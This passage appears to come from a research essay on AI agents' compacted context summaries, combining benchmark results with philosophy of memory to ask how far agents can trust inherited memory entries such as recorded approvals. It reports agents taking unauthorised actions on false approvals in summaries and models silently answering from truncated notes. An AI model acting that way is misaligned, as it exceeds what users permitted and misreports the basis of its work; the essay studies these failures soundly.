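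With the field mandatory, the models could not give the safe response. Many tools that agents use have required fields, so this variant is closer to practice than free text. With an empty memory, the forced answers were also usually wrong, but none matched the old total. The wrong memory therefore made the errors consistent instead of scattered, which made them harder to spot because they agreed with everything the agent did earlier. An optional field that accepted "insufficient" returned Grok's rate of wrong answers to zero and kept the OpenAI and Anthropic models at zero, but it raised Llama's rate to 48%.

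The same pattern appeared in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, where the agent had to handle an exchange using a memory that lacked the relevant details. When they could pass the customer to a human, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 85% to 100% of runs. Without that option, Grok made the wrong exchange in 92% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 79%, Gemini in 47% and Opus in 4%. Opus usually refused to act. These figures rest on only twelve cases. The benchmark also doesn't support the comparison with an empty memory, since the weakest model made a wrong exchange 92% of the time with no memory.

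Models are not consistent across tasks either. Opus never answered wrongly in the arithmetic test, but when asked for booking times from real dialogues, it gave the wrong remembered time on the answer line in 49% of runs. It marked these times "unverified", but a program that reads only the answer line could easily discard the warning.

### Memories that keep the source

Kwon's remedy is to store the information needed to recompute the answer, and to leave out the answer itself if space is short. For the shopping problem, this means keeping the two quantities and prices. With that memory, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right total in 99% of runs and Grok in all of them. A memory with the wrong conclusion never led to the right total, even when Kwon padded it with irrelevant text to at least the same length, so the benefit came from the memory's content and not its length.

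Keeping the conclusion as well did little harm. Llama's success rate fell to 95%, apparently because it sometimes went back to the old total, and stronger models were unaffected. But the conclusion takes up space, and Kwon found that performance dropped sharply once the source no longer fitted. A 600-character note could list 14 purchases in full, but with 16 purchases it left one out, and no model could recover the total.

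In all 96 runs with such shortened notes, Opus added up the purchases it could see and gave the result without comment. When the note also stated how many of the original items remained, Opus mentioned the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 runs, but Llama did so in only 6. A more reliable check is to have a program compute the total from both the full and shortened lists before anyone reads the note, and flag the note if the totals differ. This caught all 456 shortened notes, but it works only if the program is given the calculation the note must support.

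Deciding what counts as the source is harder outside arithmetic. Kwon tested this with conversations of about 25 turns in which an amount of money depended on a dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption, and not on livelier details. A small model summarized the conversations without knowing that the rule was important. With ordinary instructions, the share of runs in which a second model could later correct the amount fell from 46% to zero as the space for the summary shrank. With instructions to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%.

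When a stronger model wrote an ordinary running summary for the arithmetic problems, the share of successful corrections rose from 38% to 88%, because the summary included the purchases. mem0 did not improve with the same model. It stored more numbers that had never appeared in the conversation, which obscured the relevant ones. Kwon's results are thus weaker evidence against summaries by capable models than against stores that extract separate facts.

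Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In a chain of eight purchases, with a new memory written after each one, a wrong subtotal at the start left about seven of the eight running totals wrong when the memory kept only the total. Keeping the list of purchases avoided this in short chains, but after eight purchases the list no longer fit within the 200-character limit and correction failed completely.

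The system by Yang and colleagues stores the full history instead of rewriting it, and records which earlier messages the model attended to while producing later ones. When a new request arrives, the system selects the most relevant messages and, if there is room, adds the messages they relied on. A diagnosis can therefore return with the error log behind it. The system also marks messages that later ones may have superseded and ranks them lower, but does not delete them. On one set of coding tasks, it roughly halved the history in each call at comparable quality. Attention only roughly indicates what a conclusion was based on, so some links may be missing or wrong.

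### How far the experiments apply

Kwon worked alone on both papers, writing the tasks, choosing the wordings and building the scoring. The code and data are public, and most of the scoring requires only comparison with a known answer, so anyone can check the work. But the experiments use fixed seeds, and the memory-product experiments also use settings that remove randomness. Repeating them would therefore mostly reproduce the same numbers, without showing how they vary across new tasks. Several of the models were also small or old by mid-2026.

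The size of the problem in ordinary use is uncertain. The danger Kwon describes arises when an answer depends on a small, identifiable set of facts. Two models that classified real agent transcripts put the share of such cases at 61% and 99%.

Independent experiments found an effect in the same direction but suggest it is smaller. In Chu's controlled comparison, agents took unauthorised actions in a fifth of runs when their summaries contained false approvals, over three times as often as without them. Three differences could explain why this is far below the 81% in Kwon's access-control test. Chu's agents had a whole task to carry out, with other information in view, while Kwon's faced a single decision with one relevant fact. The two experiments used different models. Kwon's rate is also per request, in a set where most requests would expose the error, while Chu's is per run.

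## What authority an inherited memory deserves

In Kwon's experiments, agents mostly acted on memories worded as plain fact. Whether they should have depends on what justifies a belief based on memory, meaning what makes it reasonable to hold even if it later turns out to be false. Philosophers have long asked this about people, who can rarely go back to the source of a belief. Language models may not have beliefs in the same sense, but an agent still has to decide whether to act on a memory, and most of the same reasons for and against apply.

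### Can memory create justification?

Most people who know that an assassin shot Abraham Lincoln in Ford's Theater have forgotten how they learned it, but they still seem justified in believing it. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, uses this example to defend preservationism, the view that memory can preserve justification from other sources, such as a reliable teacher, but cannot add any. On this view, the teacher's evidence still supports the belief after the person has forgotten the teacher, and a belief that began as a careless guess does not become justified just because someone has remembered it for a long time.

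Tyler Burge gave the best-known argument in *Content Preservation* (1993). He holds that memory keeps the support for a proof's early steps in place while a person works on the later ones. Someone who reaches the tenth step no longer has the reasons for the second in mind. If using the second step meant adding a premise such as "I seem to remember establishing this", every long proof would partly be an argument about the prover's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes his remark that "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory". According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge thinks that the support memory preserves does not depend on how reliable the memory process is.

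Christensen and Kornblith object that memory reconstructs what it delivers, so any inference that takes time rests partly on experience and not on reasoning alone. *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation* sides with Burge but accepts that his view needs a mechanism that preserves content. The mechanism it proposes is named after anaphora, the way a word like *she* gets its reference from an earlier word. A thought could likewise refer back to an earlier thought and take over its content without rebuilding it.

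DRM errors don't refute preservationism. The participant never saw *doctor*, so there was no justification to preserve, and preservationism correctly counts the belief as unjustified. Correct answers are harder for it to handle. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a person can produce *nurse* from the gist of the list after the exact memory has faded, just as they produce *doctor*. Neither the participant nor the experimenter can then tell from the answer sheet whether memory has preserved the justification for *nurse* or the person has made a lucky reconstruction.

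The opposing view, usually called generativism, is that memory can create justification. Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, defends it with cases in which a belief becomes justified while held in memory. In one case, which Senor retells, Nora's friends persuade her that atheists give unreliable testimony. Calvin, an atheist who is in fact very reliable, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. She believes him without thinking of her view about atheists. Years later she has forgotten that view but still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey concludes that Nora was not justified at first, because she had a reason to doubt Calvin. She is justified now, on Lackey's account, only because she has forgotten that reason.

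Senor answers that a forgotten reason to doubt can still count against a belief, just as forgotten evidence can still count for it. He also argues that the case would prove little even if Lackey's verdict were right. Calvin's word supported the belief from the start, and Nora's view of atheists cancelled that support. Forgetting would have removed the obstacle without adding any support. A source that creates justification would have to give people support they did not have before, as perception does.

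In another kind of case from Lackey, a person crosses a hotel lobby without paying attention and realises only that evening that the clock had stopped. Senor accepts that memory creates something here, namely a new belief. The usual reply, which The Brains Blog's *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) also discusses, is that the justification came from seeing the lobby, and only the belief is new. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, set demanding conditions for memory to count as a source in its own right. They argue that some cases of event completion, in which people fill in part of an event, meet these conditions.

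*Doctor* is a harder case for generativists than the clock, because the person never saw the word. Some generativists hold that seeming to remember something justifies believing it, unless one has a reason for doubt. A participant who seems to remember seeing *doctor* on the screen would then be justified but wrong. That is acceptable in itself, since a careful person can also be justified but wrong about what they see. But this view bases justification on an experience that DRM lists can produce just as easily for words that were never shown. A participant who knows how the lists work has a reason for doubt and loses the justification.

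This dispute matters for agents because compaction can delete a reason to doubt. In one of Chu's cases, the summary kept Ben Mehta's approval for renaming a folder but left out his withdrawal of it. If forgetting a reason to doubt can make a belief justified, an agent that continues from this summary may be justified in believing that it has approval. If Senor is right, that belief is unjustified because the withdrawal still counts. Lackey's verdict is easier to accept for Nora, whose doubt was baseless, than for this agent, because Mehta really did withdraw his approval. One can also hold that the agent reasoned well and still blame the system that omitted the withdrawal.

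### Can a memory that reconstructs be reliable?

*Generative memory* (Michaelian, 2011) treats the DRM error as an example of memory working normally. When people store an experience, they select parts of it, keep the meaning but not the wording, and add what they already know. They add more when they retrieve it. People shown part of a scene, for instance, often remember seeing a little beyond its edges, which psychologists call boundary extension. Michaelian says that such a person genuinely remembers the scene, even though they didn't see all of it, provided that the memory is accurate, does not go too far beyond the original, and comes from a reliable system. He admits that "too far" is vague and doubts that anyone can make it precise.

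Michaelian argues that such a system can be reliable because of source monitoring, in which people use signs such as sensory detail to tell real events from imagined ones. This usually works but sometimes fails. He combines this with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. It follows that memory can justify a belief whose content it partly made up.

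The main weakness is that he explains how memory could be reliable without measuring how often it is right. The number of known distortions doesn't show how reliable memory is either, because psychologists study distortions to learn about normal memory, much as they study visual illusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports Shanton's opposing view that constructive recollection is generally unreliable.

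Mak's registered report gives a rough measure of how reliable recall is. About 75% of the words that people wrote straight after studying had been on the lists, compared with 65% after a night's sleep and 52% after a day awake. If reliability means the share of answers that are true, sleep made recall more reliable than a day awake did, although the sleepers wrote no fewer lures. People were asked to write every word they could remember, so some answers were probably guesses that they did not believe. Still, about half of the words people wrote after a day awake were wrong, and few reliabilists would call that reliable. Memory is probably more accurate outside the laboratory, where people usually remember things that matter more to them and fit what they already know.

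Michaelian's argument does not carry over to current context summaries because it depends on memories bearing signs of their origin, which a compactor's plain statements usually lack. An agent could not monitor the sources of such statements unless the system recorded them.

### Memory or testimony

A summary could be the agent's own memory or a report from somebody else. For reports, some philosophers follow Thomas Reid and allow a listener to believe a speaker unless there is reason not to. Others follow David Hume and require independent grounds for thinking the speaker competent and sincere. Burge applies one rule, the Acceptance Principle, to both memory and testimony. A person may accept anything intelligible that memory or another speaker presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it.

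Some philosophers treat memory as a kind of testimony, in which remembering is like reading one's own diary. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an objection from Barnett. Suppose someone formed one belief on good evidence and another on weak evidence, and has forgotten the evidence for both. On the diary view, the two beliefs are now equally justified, because the diary records both in the same way. Barnett thinks this is wrong for human memory, but it fairly describes a context summary, where a line based on a tool output looks the same as one based on a hunch.

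In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argue that a written record can be part of someone's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always consults a notebook where he writes down what he needs to know, including the address of a museum. Inga remembers the address. In a passage reprinted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Clark and Chalmers conclude that "the notebook plays for Otto the same role that memory plays for Inga".

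"The Extended Mind" sets four conditions for treating a record such as Otto's notebook as part of a person's beliefs. The person rarely acts on the matter without consulting the record, can easily get at it, automatically accepts what it contains, and put the information there because he had already accepted it. A context summary meets the first three conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook does, but it meets the fourth only in part. If the agent read a file path and the compactor copied it, the entry is there because an earlier call had accepted it. If the compactor invented a to-do, no earlier call had accepted it. Otto would be in the same position if a helper sometimes wrote in his notebook in Otto's handwriting.

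Michaelian rejects the comparison between Otto and Inga for a different reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Otto's notebook only keeps what he wrote, whereas human memory also adds to what it stores. A context summary adds things too, so in this respect it resembles Inga's memory more than Otto's notebook. That does not make the summary more trustworthy, because adding things is what produces errors.

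Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, introduced quasi-memory, a concept that fits the agent's position better. Quasi-memory is knowledge of a past event that is like memory, except that someone else may have been the one who was aware of the event. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the person who remembers the event is the one who was aware of it. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, points out that someone who quasi-remembers doing something can infer that somebody did it, but that this leaves open whether they did it themselves.

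Shoemaker excludes knowledge that people infer from diaries or photographs, but this doesn't by itself rule out summaries, because a language model also reads its own recent exchange as text. Shoemaker's other conditions are more useful. Somebody must have been aware of the event at the time, and the present knowledge must exist because of that awareness. A summary entry such as "the tests passed" meets these conditions if an earlier call saw the test output and the compactor took the entry from it, whether or not that call was the same agent. An invented entry fails because no call was ever aware of the event.

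| | Own recall | Another person's report | Context summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was aware of the event | The person remembering | The speaker, or someone the speaker relied on | An earlier call, or nobody if the compactor invented the entry |
| Signs of where it came from | Sensory detail, setting, related memories | The speaker's account of how they know | Only what the compactor wrote down |
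| Who can answer questions about it | The person, up to a point | The speaker | Nobody, because the call that wrote it has ended |
| Reason to suspect deceit | None | Sometimes | Little in ordinary use |

So a summary is closer to testimony from a witness who is no longer there to answer questions. Deceit is rarely the problem, so the agent's trust should depend on how competent the compactor is at each kind of entry. Codex's notice attributing the summary to another model is sensible because it prepares the agent to read it as a report.

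### Three policies for one entry

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's shared drive. Its context fills, and the summary it continues from contains the line "the user approved the deletion". The agent's next step would permanently delete a folder. The same line could have come from any of four histories:

- The user approved deleting this folder.
- The user approved it and later withdrew the approval.
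- The user approved deleting a different folder.
- The agent proposed the deletion, and the user never answered.

An agent that trusts its memory by default deletes the folder in all four cases. This policy lets the agent keep working, and most summary entries are correct. Burge's principle seems to support it, since the line is intelligible and nothing in the summary contradicts it. But the principle makes an exception when there are stronger reasons not to accept a claim, and those reasons can come from outside the summary. Someone who knows that compactors rarely invent file names but often invent next steps has a reason to trust a summary's file names more than its next steps.

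The cost of an error is another reason. Let *p* be the probability that the approval is real and covers this folder, *L* the cost of a wrong deletion, and *a* the cost of asking the user. Acting on the entry has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking costs *a* whatever the answer. So the agent should act without asking only if

*p* > 1 − *a*/*L*

If *p* is 0.9, roughly the share of decisions and to-dos that Min and Chen's annotating models judged correct, acting is better only when a wrong deletion is less than ten times as bad as asking. Moving the folder to a recycle bin might meet that condition. If losing the folder would be a thousand times as bad as asking, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure. *p* may well be above 0.9 for approvals, because false approvals were rare in Chu's summaries. But Chu counted them per summary, so the results don't show what share of recorded approvals are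 false. It is hard to see how one unsourced sentence could make an agent 99.9% sure.

Distrust by default works well for this one decision, because asking the user prevents a mistake in three of the four cases. It fails as a general policy. Suppose the user says yes, the agent starts work on the drive, and the context fills again before the agent reaches the folder. The new summary contains the same line, and the agent has no more reason to trust it than before, so it will have to ask again after every compaction.

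An agent that distrusts everything in its summary must also distrust the entries that make it careful. Suppose the user's instruction to delete nothing without approval survives only in the summary. If the agent disregards both the instruction and the recorded approval, it is left with a task to tidy the drive and no reason to hold back. In practice, designers would tell it to distrust permissions and obey restrictions, but that policy already treats the two kinds of entry differently.

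More fundamentally, as with Kwon's instruction to escalate, distrust cannot help an agent with no other evidence separate true entries from false ones. Human sceptics face a related difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Don Locke's argument that anyone who tries to show that memory is unreliable must cite past failures, which they know of through memory. Engineers can escape this difficulty by comparing summaries with stored transcripts, but an agent that has only the summary cannot make that comparison.

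Under a graded policy, the agent trusts an entry according to its kind and how much harm a mistake could do. People already do something like this with testimony. *The Pragmatic Dimension Of Premise Acceptability* (2002) contrasts a mistaken belief that only gets someone out of bed for a minute with a juror's belief in the only witness to a murder, which could lead to an execution if it is wrong. Even a juror with no particular reason to doubt the witness may need more evidence before voting to convict.

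On the shared drive, the agent could use file paths from its inherited memory without checking them first, because compactors mostly copy paths correctly and a wrong one usually fails at once. It should compare a to-do with the user's instruction before acting on it. It should obey a recorded restriction until it has checked whether the restriction is real, since obeying a false one usually causes only a delay. Before acting on a recorded permission to do something irreversible, it needs evidence beyond the memory entry.

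| What happened | Trust by default | Distrust by default | Graded trust, with access to the user's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved deleting this folder | Deletes, correctly | Asks needlessly | Finds the approval and deletes |
| The user approved, then withdrew | Deletes by mistake | Asks | Finds the withdrawal, if it reads the later messages |
| The user approved a different folder | Deletes by mistake | Asks | Sees from the user's words that the folder is different |
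| The user never answered | Deletes by mistake | Asks | Finds no approval and asks |

The last column assumes that the agent has something to consult. The entry needs provenance, such as a pointer to the message in which the user gave approval. The agent can then take the content from the user's own words instead of the compactor's version, much as anaphoric thinking is supposed to take over an earlier thought. But the pointer proves only that the user once approved. To find out whether the user later withdrew approval, the agent has to search the messages that followed, or the system has to keep an up-to-date list of approvals.

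Summaries also have to preserve hedges. "The agent assumed that the user approved" and "the user approved" call for different next steps, and only the compactor can record which one is true. Hedges give weaker protection than pointers, because a compactor that misreads the history will state its mistake without a hedge.

The agent also needs a second source for actions with serious consequences. It could be the stored messages, a permission log or the user, but it has to be independent of the summary. A later summary that repeats the approval is not independent, because the compactor copied the approval from the earlier one. If the agent says after compaction that it has permission, that statement is not independent either. The source must also be at least as current as the summary, as the staff directory was in Kwon's test.

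Graded trust has a weakness, because the agent may use the same summary to judge how harmful an error would be. If the compactor has also described the folder as "temporary copies", deletion will seem low-risk and the agent will ask for less evidence. It is safer to judge the harm by the type of action, so that a permanent delete command requires a second source however the summary describes the files. The agent will then sometimes check before deleting files that were worthless.

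### Confidence in the theme and in the detail

Someone who recalls *doctor* after studying the medical list is wrong about the word but right about the subject. Their confidence that the list was medical may therefore be warranted even though their confidence that *doctor* was on it is not. One reason is that a vaguer claim is true in more circumstances. Bernecker and Grundmann use a similar point to defend generativism. In their cases of incomplete remembering, memory drops part of a belief that the person formed carelessly, and what remains is more likely to be true. The other reason is that people tend to remember a theme longer than the exact words.

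Similarly, an agent working on the shared drive can read "the user approved the deletion" as evidence that a deletion came up during the task. That weaker claim is true in all four histories, so the agent can rely on it and search the user's messages for the word *delete*. But the claim doesn't justify deleting anything, because permission depends on the details the claim leaves out.

The human pattern applies only partly to AI summaries. People lose exact words first, but compactors copy most names and numbers correctly, so an agent has better grounds for trusting a file path in its summary than a person has for trusting a recalled word. The details in a summary that deserve the most suspicion are often short and ordinary, such as who approved something, which folder they meant and whether the approval still holds.
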